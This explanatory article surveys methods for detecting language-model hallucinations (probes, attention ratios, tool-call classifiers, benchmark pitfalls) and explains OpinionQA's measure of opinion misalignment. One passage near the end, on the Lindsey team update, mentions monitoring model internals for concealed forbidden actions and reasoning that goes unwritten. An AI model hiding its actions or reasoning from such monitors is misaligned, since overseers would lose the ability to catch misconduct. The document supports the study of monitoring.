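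A probe with an AUROC of 0.90 still makes many mistakes. Suppose a set of long answers contains 1,000 names and dates, of which 100 are invented. At the cut-off in the table, the probe would correctly flag 72 of the invented ones and wrongly flag 90 of the 900 real ones. Its precision would be 44%, so more than half of its warnings would be wrong.

Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to stop an answer and replace it with "I don't know" as soon as any token's score passed a cut-off. Without the probe, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of SimpleQA questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. A stricter cut-off raised accuracy on attempted questions, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers.

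The method also has difficulty with false connections between real things, such as when a chatbot credits a bridge to the wrong engineer. The labeling system sometimes marked the whole phrase in such cases, but the researchers list these errors as a main limitation.

### Whether an answer rests on the supplied document

When a chatbot answers from a document, a detector can look at attention, the mechanism by which the model draws on earlier tokens. For each new token, each attention head gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. A detector can compare the weights on the document with those on the text the model has already written:

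document ratio = D/(D + G)

For each attention head, the detector takes the average weight on a document token and divides it by the sum of that average and the average weight on a token of the answer so far. For example, if a head gives each of 300 document tokens a weight of 0.003 and each of 100 answer tokens a weight of 0.001, the ratio is 0.75. A model has hundreds of heads or more, and the detector uses the ratios from all of them in a classifier trained on examples of supported and unsupported passages. If the ratios fall during a sentence in the heads that best separate the two kinds of passage, the model may be continuing from its own words instead of using the document.

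The ratio shows where the model took information from, but not whether the model used that information correctly. When summarizing a study, a model could draw heavily on a sentence about a trial in mice and still write that the drug works in people. *MULTIHALUDET* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) reports that detectors using simple attention ratios have had limited success at separating true from false output.

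Other detectors use the outputs of the attention heads, not just the attention weights. Miyazato, Kitada and Harada (2026), in *EnsemHalDet*, trained a separate linear probe on the output of every attention head and on the hidden state of every layer, then combined the best probes. They tested three models on two sets of questions about images. The combined attention probes had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.87, and the combined hidden-state probes 0.76 to 0.86. The hidden-state probes did better in five of the six comparisons, though mostly by small margins. SAPLMA scored 0.62 to 0.85 on the same tests. A wrong answer could come from misreading the image or from missing knowledge, so the results do not measure only faithfulness to the image.

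Hidden states can also help detect claims that a source document doesn't support. Obeso and colleagues cite a 2024 study by CH-Wang and colleagues, who trained probes to mark unsupported passages while a model wrote a summary. *SEReDeEP* (2025) adds semantic entropy probes to an existing detector for answers based on retrieved documents. It reports that using a probe instead of repeated sampling lowers precision by about 10%.

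### Wrong tool calls

An agent is a chatbot that can also use other software, called tools. To calculate a loan payment, for example, it writes the name of a calculator followed by the amount, interest rate and term. A wrong number in this request can look as plausible as an invented date, and the software may act on it before anyone reads it.

In *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect wrong tool calls in tasks involving arithmetic, finance, health, sustainability and shopping. They labeled a call as wrong if the tool's name or the values passed to it did not match a reference call. The classifiers read the model's last-layer activity at the tool's name, the values and the closing bracket, so they can block a call before the tool runs. In the table, precision and recall refer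 to wrong calls, and the last column shows the accuracy of approving every call.

| Model | Wrong calls | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Accuracy of approving all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 587 of 2,411 | 86% | 53% | 86% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,036 of 2,411 | 71% | 61% | 73% | 57% |
| Qwen 7B | 333 of 2,000 | 34% | 62% | 74% | 83% |

For GPT-OSS-20B, most of the classifier's warnings were right, but it missed almost half of the wrong calls. For Qwen 7B, it caught about 206 wrong calls but also flagged about 400 correct ones, so it was less accurate than approving every call. Whether these errors are acceptable depends on what happens after a warning. Asking the user to confirm a payment takes a few seconds, while blocking 400 correct calls would make the agent hard to use.

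The published results for the first two models cover all 2,411 calls, although the researchers say they held back only a fifth for testing. The figures may therefore include calls used for training, in which case performance on new calls could be worse.

Generating each call three times and checking whether the results agreed gave a precision of 99–100%. This method's recall was 79% for GPT-OSS-20B and 73% for Llama 3.1 8B, higher than the classifier's, but only about 45% for Qwen 7B. The comparison with the classifier is rough because the accuracies reported for this method imply a different share of wrong calls for Llama and Qwen. Still, for these short and exact outputs, repetition seems worth the extra computation unless speed matters more.

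### What a probe may have learned instead of truth

A probe learns whatever separates true from false answers in its training data, which may not be truth itself. It might learn familiarity instead, since models have internal features that respond to familiar names. If most of the false answers in the training data concern little-known people, a probe can score well by detecting whether a person is famous, but it would then miss false claims about famous people.

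SAPLMA's training data partly prevent the classifier from relying on familiarity, because the same names appear in true and false sentences. "Hydrogen" appears in both, for example, although it probably occurs more often with "1", its atomic number, than with "34". Some of Azaria and Mitchell's examples show that the classifier did not simply give common phrases higher scores. OPT gave "The Earth is flat" a higher probability than "The world is round and rotates", but SAPLMA gave the first sentence a truth score of 0.03 and the second 0.62. But it also gave only 0.05 to the true sentence "Kevin Durant is basketeer", which uses a rare word for a basketball player.

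*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested this more systematically by training probes on true and false statements and applying them to altered versions of the same statements. It concluded that representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance, so a probe may fail on a true statement merely because its form is unusual.

A probe can also learn to recognize the subject or type of question. Kossen and colleagues suggest that a probe trained on correctness may recognize fields in which the model is often wrong, which does not help with fields missing from its training data. Their own probes had a similar problem on a set of biomedical questions, where they predicted Llama 2 7B's entropy very well even from early layers. The researchers think the probes were recognizing yes-or-no questions, which tend to have low entropy because few answers are possible.

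A detector can separate true answers from false ones by their style if the two come from different sources. Alvi and colleagues built one of their test sets by pairing the reference answers to trivia questions with false answers written by Gemma 2 2B, so a classifier could do well on it by recognizing Gemma's style. Their detector's AUROC of up to 0.986 on English questions is therefore weaker evidence that it detects falsehood than a lower score would be on answers that all came from one model.

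Finally, a probe may have learned to detect the model's uncertainty. Semantic entropy probes are designed to do this, and Kossen and colleagues tested whether they work. The researchers gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, which raised its accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered the average entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's scores also fell, even though its training had included no such passages. This is good evidence that the probe tracks uncertainty, but a model can be wrong without being uncertain.

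Obeso and colleagues' probes also work on text by other models, so they seem to use more than the uncertainty of the model that wrote the text. When a second model reads a finished answer, its hidden states contain no record of how uncertain the first model was. Detection then has to rely on the second model's knowledge or on clues in the text. Larger models made better detectors, and text by smaller models was easier to check, which fits the idea that detection relies on knowledge. But the larger detectors also had more trainable parameters, which may explain part of their advantage.

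### New subjects, languages and models

How well a probe transfers depends on how much the new material differs from its training data. Obeso and colleagues' probes did as well on medical questions as on the general questions they were trained on, and they also detected wrong answers to mathematics problems. Answer length mattered more. On short trivia answers, linear probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of specialized probes. Probes trained only on trivia stayed about 0.10 behind on long answers, even with more training data. Short answers are much cheaper to label, but training on them is a poor substitute for training on the long answers that people often want from chatbots.

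Other detectors transfer less well. The neuron-based classifiers described earlier did little better than guessing on new subjects, although some of the tests involved tasks other than answering factual questions.

To test their detector in other languages, Alvi and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to translate their questions and answers into French, Bangla and Amharic. They report that it outperformed the alternatives across these languages without changes to the underlying models. But because the errors were translated from English, the test would not include different mistakes that models may make when they answer in Amharic.

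Labeled answers transfer between models more easily than probes do. The hidden state has 2,880 numbers in GPT-OSS-20B, 3,584 in Qwen 7B and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B, so a linear probe built for one of these models cannot run on the others. However, a probe for Mistral Small 24B did about as well when trained on answers written by Llama 3.1 8B as when trained on Mistral's own. A developer can therefore reuse the labeled answers, which are expensive to produce, and repeat only the fitting step for each new model, which takes little compute.

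### Practical limits

Users of a chatbot on a website or through a typical paid API cannot build a probe for it, because the company provides only the text and perhaps some token probabilities. They can partly work around this by running the chatbot's answer through an open model that has a probe. When Obeso and colleagues tried this with five open models, AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when each probe checked its own model's answers. The method requires running a second model, however, and a small open model may not have learned the facts needed to check a leading chatbot's answers.

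Labeling errors also limit accuracy. When Obeso and colleagues inserted 904 known errors into Wikipedia passages, their labeling system found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. A human who checked 50 of the system's labels agreed with 84% of them. A probe trained on these labels learns some of their mistakes, and a test that uses the same labels may count a correct warning as a false alarm.

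Developers also have to fit a new probe whenever they replace the model, and should at least test the old one again after further training. Another drawback is that adapters can change what the chatbot writes. Penalizing such changes during training kept Llama 3.1 8B's output close to the original with little loss of detection accuracy. A plain linear probe leaves the output unchanged and adds almost no computation.

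Developers have other reasons to monitor internal activity. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explained that Anthropic's team was giving this work more weight because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

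*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents one tool of this kind. One model describes a hidden state in words, and another tries to reconstruct the numbers that make up that state from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so a description could itself contain false claims.

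Lindsey is mainly concerned with misconduct, such as attempts to hide forbidden actions, and the team's judgment is not a measurement of how well a probe finds a wrong date. But Obeso and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their own probes, which they consider too unreliable for real products. For now, when a probe gives a name a high score, it is better to look the name up than to delete it.

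## Testing a detector and choosing between methods

The reliability of a detector's warnings depends on both the detector and how often the chatbot is wrong. Suppose a detector flags 80% of false claims (its recall) and wrongly flags 10% of true ones (its false-alarm rate). The table shows the results when it checks 1,000 claims.

| Share of claims that are false | False claims flagged | True claims flagged | Precision | False claims among those that pass |
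|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 30% | 10 of 865 (1.2%) |
| 30% | 240 of 300 | 70 of 700 | 77% | 60 of 690 (8.7%) |
| 50% | 400 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 89% | 100 of 550 (18.2%) |

In general, if b is the share of claims that are false (the base rate), r the recall and f the false-alarm rate:

precision = rb/(rb + f(1 − b))

Researchers often test detectors on sets in which half the answers are false. A detector with 89% precision on such a set would have only 30% precision with a chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time. AUROC doesn't reflect this drop, because it doesn't depend on the share of false answers. Because precision does depend on that share, it also falls when the chatbot improves, unless the detector improves too.

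### Setting the cut-off

A low cut-off catches more errors but causes more false alarms, so the right choice depends on what each mistake costs. Let M be the extra cost of missing a false claim instead of catching it, and F the cost of a false alarm. If a claim has a probability p of being false, letting it pass costs pM on average and flagging it costs (1 − p)F. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

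p > F/(F + M)

If missing an error is 19 times as bad as raising a false alarm, the detector should flag every claim with at least a 5% chance of being false. If the two are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%. The same reasoning gives the abstention thresholds in the scoring rules described earlier.

This formula needs a calibrated probability, which few detectors provide. The alternative is to try several cut-offs on labeled examples and count the mistakes. The table shows the results for an invented detector. The last two columns show how many times as bad as a false alarm a missed error must be for each cut-off to be the best choice.

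| Cut-off | Recall | False-alarm rate | Cheapest if 5% of claims are false | Cheapest if 30% are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 2% | 0.8 to 5 times | 0.1 to 0.6 times |
| Medium | 80% | 10% | 5 to 36 times | 0.6 to 4.4 times |
| Loose | 96% | 40% | 36 to 285 times | 4.4 to 35 times |
| Flag everything | 100% | 100% | over 285 times | over 35 times |

For example, if 5% of 1,000 claims are false, moving from the strict to the medium cut-off catches 15 more false claims and adds 76 false alarms. The change is worthwhile if a missed error is more than about five times (76/15) as bad as a false alarm. If 30% of the claims are false and a missed error is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, checking every claim is better than using the detector.

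These calculations need good estimates of recall and the false-alarm rate. If a test contains 50 false claims and the detector catches 40, the margin of error on its recall is about 11 percentage points either way. If 5% of a chatbot's claims are false, someone would have to check about 1,000 claims to find those 50. Published tests can be much smaller. One programming test used by Li and colleagues had 33 answers, and SelfCheckGPT's AUROC on it was 0.53, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.31 to 0.76.

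### Recoverable and persistent errors

An average score can also hide large differences in how well a method handles different types of error. To measure these differences, Kim and colleagues tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The models answered questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA without any documents to consult.

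The researchers first sorted the questions that each model got wrong with a re-elicitation test. They asked each question in 30 different wordings, combined with several instructions and sampling settings, none of which added a hint. They then applied three rules:

- If any version produced the right answer, the error was recoverable.
- If no version did, but the model admitted doubt at least once, the question counted as expressed uncertainty.
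- If every version produced a confident wrong answer, the error was persistent.

About ten wordings gave nearly the same labels as all 30, so the researchers recommend ten. Testing more wordings can change an error's label from persistent to recoverable but never the reverse, so the measured share of persistent errors is an upper limit.

Kim and colleagues call recoverable errors "semantic illusions", after a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People often answer "two" even though they know it was Noah. Kim and colleagues call persistent errors "confabulations", whereas Farquhar and colleagues use that word for errors that vary. A detector that finds one kind of confabulation well may therefore be poor at finding the other.

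The researchers labeled the questions twice, the second time after adding an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. The table shows the share of each type and the average scores from seven uncertainty-based detectors. A higher score means the detector rated the answer as more suspect.

| Type | Share | Score | Missed | Share, doubt invited | Score, doubt invited | Missed, doubt invited |
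|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable | 62% | 0.43 | 35.6% | 64% | 0.42 | 35.9% |
| Persistent | 36% | 0.54 | 34.2% | 4% | 0.42 | 50.4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 0.61 | 22.9% | 32% | 0.57 | 30.8% |

The researchers put together the questions for the study, so the shares do not measure how common each type is in ordinary use.

Kim and colleagues conclude that detectors mostly detect answers that already admit doubt, because the detectors gave their highest scores to questions labeled "expressed uncertainty". But a question received this label if the model admitted doubt under any condition, while the detectors saw only the original prompt. When the researchers invited doubt, almost all of the increase in expressed uncertainty came from questions previously labeled persistent errors, to which the model had given only confident wrong answers. A detector would probably have been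 right to give those answers high scores. The 2% in the first labeling is clearer evidence for the researchers' conclusion, but it covers very few questions.

The evidence that persistent errors are harder to detect is also mixed. In the first labeling, the seven detectors missed persistent errors slightly less often than recoverable ones. But across all the methods, detection was about 6% lower for persistent errors. In the labeling that invited doubt, the seven detectors missed half of the persistent errors, but only 4% of the questions still counted as persistent errors. Miss rates also varied between detectors, with standard deviations of 21 to 34 percentage points. The reported measures do not include false alarms on correct answers, and a detector that flagged every answer would have a miss rate of zero.

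The result may be mixed partly because a persistent error can produce a different wrong answer each time. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. If no rewording of the question produced the right date, the error would count as persistent, but repeated sampling would easily detect it because the answers differ.

The two types differ much more clearly in how easy they are to correct. The seven uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the recoverable errors they detected, but only 2–4% of the persistent ones. Methods that added outside knowledge corrected about 20% of persistent errors. Among the uncertainty-based methods, those that used the model's internal activity were best at detecting persistent errors, and those that relied on the answer's wording were worst. Each of these groups contained only two to four methods, and some methods belonged to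 more than one.

Chatbot users cannot apply the re-elicitation test directly because it requires knowing the right answer. For a typical recoverable error, only 13–17% of the wordings produced the right answer, so a majority vote would usually give a wrong one.

Inviting a model to express doubt is easier than using a detector, and it reduced the share of persistent errors from 36% to 4% without one. But it can also make a model withhold correct answers, as happened when researchers gave a small Qwen model the option to abstain.

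### Scores produced by the benchmark

A detector can score well on a test without detecting false statements if the test's true and false answers also differ in some other way. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) checked six question-and-answer datasets for this problem. It tested 22 detection methods on Llama 3.3 70B and a few of them on 11 other open models.

In four of the six sets, the model's input includes both a right answer and a false one. The researchers tested how well wording alone distinguishes the two by building a control that compares the words in the answers without access to the model. The control had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, a widely used set of general questions. It scored 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical ones and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. A detector that reaches 0.95 on HaluEval may therefore have learned only how the false answers are written.

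The researchers checked this with DRIFT, their own probe, which compares the model's hidden states at four layers. DRIFT scored 0.96 on HaluEval in the original format, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers.

The text in the other two sets does not include a pair of answers. On HaluBench, one of these sets, DRIFT and the older probe SAPLMA both scored 0.91, and both averaged about 0.88 across the 12 models. SelfCheckGPT scored 0.54 with Llama 3.3 70B. But the control scored 0.77 on HaluBench, so the wording partly reveals the answer there too. The researchers elsewhere describe the control as close to guessing on sets of this type, which does not match their results table.

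Hussain and Kantarcioglu's results table shows that most methods did not do much better than guessing on the other set, RAGTruth, the collection of answers based on supplied documents. They conclude that no method did, and they put every AUROC between 0.43 and 0.57, but the table also contains a score of 0.78, for a method that measures how much hidden states vary across ten answers, and one of 0.39.

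Probes also transferred badly. When the researchers trained DRIFT on medical questions and tested it on HaluBench, its AUROC was 0.33. At that level, the probe usually ranks true answers as more suspect than false ones, which is worse than guessing.

### Word overlap, answer length and wrong labels

Testing a detector requires first deciding which answers are false. Many studies have done this automatically, by measuring how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that such measures consistently overstate how well detectors work. When the researchers replaced word overlap with a language model whose judgments they had checked against people's, every detector's score dropped steeply.

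Grading by word overlap can reject right answers and accept wrong ones. Suppose the reference answer to a question about the Lindholm Bridge is "1903". The answer "The Lindholm Bridge opened in 1903" is right, but only one of its six words matches. Its F1, which combines the share of the answer's words that match with the share of the reference's words that it covers, is 29%, so a grader that requires 30% would mark it false. If the reference is instead "The bridge opened in 1903", the wrong answer "The bridge opened in 1905" matches four words out of five and passes.

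Mistakes like the one about "1903" affect long answers most, so a detector can score well by flagging long answers. *The Illusion of Progress* found that answer length alone could match complex detectors. Length may be partly a real sign of error, since a model that doesn't know the answer may write more. But long answers can also be right, and the researchers warn against relying on length in high-stakes uses. Length is more useful as a baseline, because a detector that can't beat it isn't worth the added complexity.

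Labels from a language model can also be wrong. Suppose a test has 2,000 answers, of which 100 are false, and 5% of the labels are wrong at random. The labeler would mark 190 answers as false, including 95 of the 100 false ones and 95 of the 1,900 true ones. A perfect detector would flag only the 100 false answers, so it would catch 95 of the 190 answers labeled false, and its measured recall would be 50%.

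Random labeling mistakes make a good detector look worse, but mistakes that follow a pattern can make a bad detector look better if it shares that pattern. For example, if the labeler and the detector both tend to mark long answers as false, they will agree even where both are wrong.

### Results across tasks

Li and colleagues created OpenHalDet to compare detectors under the same conditions. They tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets with four Llama and Qwen models, and ran a smaller test with Llama 3.3 70B. Each model wrote its own answers, which avoids the problem of paired answers in the prompt. GPT-4o-mini compared each answer with reference answers and labeled it as correct, a hallucination or an abstention. The researchers left out abstentions so that a detector could not raise its score by flagging "I don't know".

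The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the four main models. Like SAPLMA, MIND is a detector that reads the model's hidden states.

| Detector | Question answering | Retrieved documents | Summaries | Code | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.74–0.81 | 0.70–0.78 | 0.57–0.67 | 0.60–0.73 | 0.86–0.93 |
| MIND | 0.75–0.78 | 0.63–0.84 | 0.59–0.67 | 0.54–0.66 | 0.88–0.92 |
| Token probability | 0.67–0.76 | 0.62–0.74 | 0.54–0.64 | 0.54–0.68 | 0.66–0.83 |
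| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.68–0.77 | 0.54–0.73 | 0.59–0.64 | 0.62–0.77 | 0.60–0.79 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.63–0.74 | 0.61–0.71 | 0.59–0.70 | 0.55–0.63 | 0.60–0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59–0.66 | 0.51–0.61 | 0.52–0.56 | 0.57–0.67 | 0.58–0.63 |
| Stated confidence | 0.62–0.68 | 0.60–0.68 | 0.51–0.56 | 0.54–0.61 | 0.50–0.69 |

How well a detector works depends heavily on the task and the model. SAPLMA and MIND were good at finding wrong tool calls but did little better than guessing on some summaries. On answers from retrieved documents, MIND scored 0.63 with the smallest Llama model and 0.84 with the larger of the two main Qwen models. A detector's result on one task and model is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work on others.

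Whether access to hidden states helped depended on how the detector used them. On the smallest Llama model, detectors that used hidden states averaged 0.66, about the same as those that used token probabilities and those that used only text. CCS, a probe that learns from contrasting pairs of statements, averaged 0.57 on that model, while MIND averaged 0.75.

The amount of training data may explain some of the differences between probes. Li and colleagues measured each detector's resource use in separate runs with at most 100 examples per dataset, which left about 60 for training. SAPLMA averaged an AUROC of 0.58 in these runs, compared with 0.72 in the full test on the same four datasets and model. The small runs also had few test examples, so the exact drop is uncertain, but a developer with only a few dozen labeled answers probably won't get the results in the table.

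### Why the studies disagree

Researchers who introduce a detector have a reason to choose tests on which it does well. Neither Li and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues propose a detector, although Kim and colleagues do propose the error types that their study finds important. Hussain and Kantarcioglu include DRIFT among the best-performing detectors, but they report that SAPLMA, published in 2023, did just as well on HaluBench and slightly better on TruthfulQA. A simpler version of DRIFT, without the comparison between layers, also did at least as well on average. Their results therefore support trained probes in general more strongly than DRIFT in particular.

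The clearest disagreement is on RAGTruth, where SAPLMA scored 0.46 in *PARALLAX* and 0.70–0.78 in OpenHalDet. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 examples labelled by human experts, while Li and colleagues had each model write new answers and labelled them automatically. If experts marked a long answer as false because of one unsupported detail, the signal may also have been too weak for a probe that gives one score to the whole answer. Neither study isolates the cause of the gap.

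MIND was among the best detectors in OpenHalDet but close to guessing on most sets in *PARALLAX* because the two studies trained it differently. MIND normally learns from labels that a program generates without knowing which answers are true. For OpenHalDet, Li and colleagues instead trained it on answers labeled true or false, which made it similar to SAPLMA. They did the same with semantic entropy probes, which normally learn to predict disagreement between answers. The best results in both studies came mostly from probes trained on labeled answers, so the studies agree more than their rankings suggest.

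The studies also differ in how they treat detectors that rank answers backward. In OpenHalDet, Li and colleagues set the direction of each score using the test data, and none of their AUROCs is below 0.5. In *PARALLAX*, the detector HalluShift had an AUROC of 0.31 on HaluBench, which would be 0.69 if its scores were reversed. Someone using a detector on new answers doesn't know in advance whether its scores need reversing, so weak detectors probably look better in OpenHalDet than they would in use.

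All three studies used open models, mostly small ones, so their scores may not apply to the leading chatbots of late 2026. A developer can get more relevant figures from a test on the chatbot's own answers:

1. Collect a random sample of answers to real users' questions.
2. Check each claim against a source, and have a second person check some of the labels.
3. Record abstentions and hedged answers separately from confident errors.
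4. Keep some subjects out of training, and choose the cut-off on different examples from those in the final test.
5. Compare the detector with answer length and with token probability.
6. Report recall and false alarms at the chosen cut-off, along with the share of claims that were false.

### Matching the method to the situation

The choice of method depends first on what the user can access. The table lists the main options. Li and colleagues measured the times, in seconds per answer, with a Llama model of 3 billion parameters.

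| Access to the model | Source available | Method | Best for | Main gap | Extra delay and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Yes | Look up each claim | All errors, including persistent ones | Claims that no source covers | Minutes by hand, or several searches by a program |
| Text only | Supplied document | Entailment model | Claims the document does not support | Errors in the document itself | Low, with a small model |
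| Text only | No | Invite "I don't know" | Errors about which the model will admit doubt | Remaining confident errors, and right answers lost | Almost none |
| Text only | No | Ask five more times and compare | Errors that vary | Errors that are the same every time | About 4 seconds |
| Text only | No | Ask a second model | Errors that one model repeats | Errors that both models make | One answer from another model |
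| Token probabilities | No | Average token probability | Guesses with a low probability | Errors with a high probability | About 0.05 seconds |
| Hidden states | No, but labeled answers for training | Probe | Errors like those in its training data, including some persistent ones | New subjects and tasks | About 0.05 seconds, plus labeling and training |

Detection delays grow with model size. Hussain and Kantarcioglu estimate that with Llama 3.3 70B, SelfCheckGPT's ten extra answers take about ten minutes of processor time per question, while SAPLMA adds about 0.1 seconds once the hidden states are available.

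Combining methods helps most when they use different evidence. Hussain and Kantarcioglu combined the scores of four of their own detectors, which all used the same hidden states. Compared with the best single detector, the combination raised the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.96 on HaluBench but lowered it from 0.73 to 0.70 on TruthfulQA and from 0.57 to 0.51 on RAGTruth. Adding another detector with the same weakness gives little new information, but checking claims against a source can catch an error even when the model repeats it every time.

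In a hypothetical example, a local history society has used a chatbot to draft a booklet of 1,000 claims, 50 of them false. Its volunteers can't see token probabilities or hidden states, but they can look up a claim in their archive in two minutes and judge it correctly 95% of the time, whether it is true or false. They first run a program that queries the chatbot about each claim several times and flags the claim if the answers conflict. They then look up only the flagged claims. The program has the same 80% recall and 10% false-alarm rate as the detector at the start of this section.

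| | Look up everything | Repeat questions, then look up flagged claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to look up | 1,000 | 135 |
| Volunteers' time | 33 hours | 4.5 hours |
| False claims removed | about 47 of 50 | 38 of 50 |
| True claims wrongly removed | about 48 | about 5 |
| Precision of removals | 50% | 88% |

The combination saves time and removes far fewer true claims, because the volunteers look up fewer of them and so have fewer chances to make a mistake. But it leaves 12 false claims in the booklet, compared with two or three. The volunteers missed two of these, and the program missed the other ten, probably because the chatbot gave the same wrong answer each time.

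Looking up the remaining 865 claims would take another 29 hours and find nine or ten more errors, about three hours per error. Spending that long is worthwhile to catch a false accusation against a living person, but not a wrong bridge length. The volunteers could therefore look up every claim about living people, whether or not the program flags it, and accept a few wrong measurements in the rest of the booklet.

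## How hallucination differs from the opinion misalignment measured by OpinionQA

The detection methods described so far look for statements that are false or unsupported. But people also ask chatbots questions that have no correct answer, such as whether governments should cancel student debt. A reply can favor one side without containing any false statement.

Opinion misalignment is a difference between a model's distribution of answers to opinion questions and that of a chosen group of people. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) measured it with a set of survey questions they named OpinionQA. They use the word "opinions" for a model's answers only for brevity, and regard those answers as reflecting the people who shaped the model.

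### How OpinionQA works

The researchers took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls on topics such as guns, privacy, race and family life. The Pew Research Center conducted the polls between 2017 and 2021 with its American Trends Panel, a group of about 10,000 people across the United States. Pew also records panelists' traits, such as age, income, religion and party, so the researchers could calculate how each of 60 demographic groups answered.

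The researchers put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, with 350 million to 178 billion parameters. Four were base models, and developers had further trained the other five with human feedback. For each question, they measured the probability each model gave to each option's letter as the next token, which produced a distribution of answers from one prompt.

One of the paper's examples is a survey question about how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, prompted to answer as a Democrat, gave the four options log probabilities of −0.6, −0.8, −13.4 and −14.8. Raising e to these powers and rescaling the results to total 100% gives about 55% for "a great deal", 45% for "a fair amount" and close to zero for the other two options. The researchers left out the option of refusing to answer and compared refusals separately.

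The next step is to compare this distribution with the public's. The researchers used the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. Work is the sum of each share moved times the number of steps it moves. For ordered options, the distance equals the sum of the gaps between the two distributions' running totals. The table uses an invented public split of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%.

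| Option | Model | Public | Model, running total | Public, running total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 55% | 40% | 55% | 40% | 0.15 |
| A fair amount | 45% | 30% | 100% | 70% | 0.30 |
| Not too much | 0% | 20% | 100% | 90% | 0.10 |
| Not at all | 0% | 10% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The distance is 0.55. Alignment is then the average over all questions of

1 − W/(N − 1)

where W is the distance and N is the number of options. Dividing by N − 1, the largest possible distance, keeps the score between 0 and 1. For the gun question, alignment is 1 − 0.55/3, or about 0.82.

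This distance depends on the order of the options. If everyone in a group answered "a great deal", a model that always answered "a fair amount" would score 0.67 and one that always answered "not at all" would score 0. A measure that ignored the order would give both models the same score.

However, a model can score high without having learned anything about the public. One that gave each option 25% would have an alignment of 0.83 in this example, slightly higher than text-davinci-003's.

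Santurkar and colleagues used the alignment score to define three measures:

- Representativeness is a model's alignment with the whole public, or with one group, when the prompt contains only the question.
- Steerability is its alignment with a group when the prompt asks it to answer as a member. The researchers tried three ways of describing the group and kept the best for each question.
- Consistency is the share of topics on which the group closest to the model is also the closest overall. It has nothing to do with whether a model repeats an answer.

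### The 2023 results

In OpinionQA, each of the 60 demographic groups was closer to the general public's opinions than any of the nine models was. Most models agreed with the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans agreed with each other on climate change. All nine models are now obsolete, so their scores are of historical interest.

Human feedback made OpenAI's models less representative. The table compares the OpinionQA scores of two base models with those of text-davinci-003, as reprinted in *PersonalLLM* (2024), a later study of how to adapt models to individual users.

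| Group | ada (base) | j1-jumbo (base) | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 0.799 | 0.792 | 0.721 |
| Conservative | 0.810 | 0.796 | 0.684 |
| Democrat | 0.804 | 0.800 | 0.719 |
| Republican | 0.805 | 0.791 | 0.680 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.833 | 0.828 | 0.693 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.807 | 0.797 | 0.708 |

Santurkar and colleagues describe a shift toward liberal, educated and wealthy people. The shift is relative, because text-davinci-003 was further from every group in the table than the base models were. It had moved away from liberals too, but less than from conservatives.

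Much of the drop occurred because the model concentrated on a single answer. On most questions, text-davinci-003 gave one option a probability above 99%. Its approval of Joe Biden was over 99%, though even Democrats are more divided than that. To test this explanation, the researchers replaced each group's distribution with its most common answer. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 came close to the most common answers of liberals and moderates. Judged only by those answers, it would have seemed highly representative of Democrats.

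The raters may explain part of the lean. OpenAI had reported that its raters for an earlier model were mostly young, and many had college degrees. Almost none were 65 or older, an age group that all nine models represented poorly. But the researchers could not confirm the connection, because the data and raters behind OpenAI's commercial models were not public.

Researchers asked models to answer 500 contentious questions as a member of each of 22 groups, which helped only a little. Most models moved closer to the group, but by similar amounts for all groups, so those that had represented liberals better than conservatives still did. Consistency across topics ranged from 0.39 to 0.62. For example, text-davinci-003 leaned liberal overall but was closest to conservatives on religion.

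### Tests of newer models

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison between base and post-trained models with 59 economic questions from one of the same Pew polls. It used three pairs of open models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families. Each model played a member of the public being interviewed and answered in its own words, and a language model then assigned each answer to one of four options.

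The average Wasserstein distance from the human answers was 0.42 to 0.46 for the base models and 0.57 to 0.70 for the post-trained ones. Giving every option 25% would produce a distance of 0.58. The base models were closer to the human answers than this baseline in 20 of 21 comparisons, so spreading their answers evenly does not fully explain their closeness to the public. On a measure that ignores the order of the options, they were closer in only 11 of 21.

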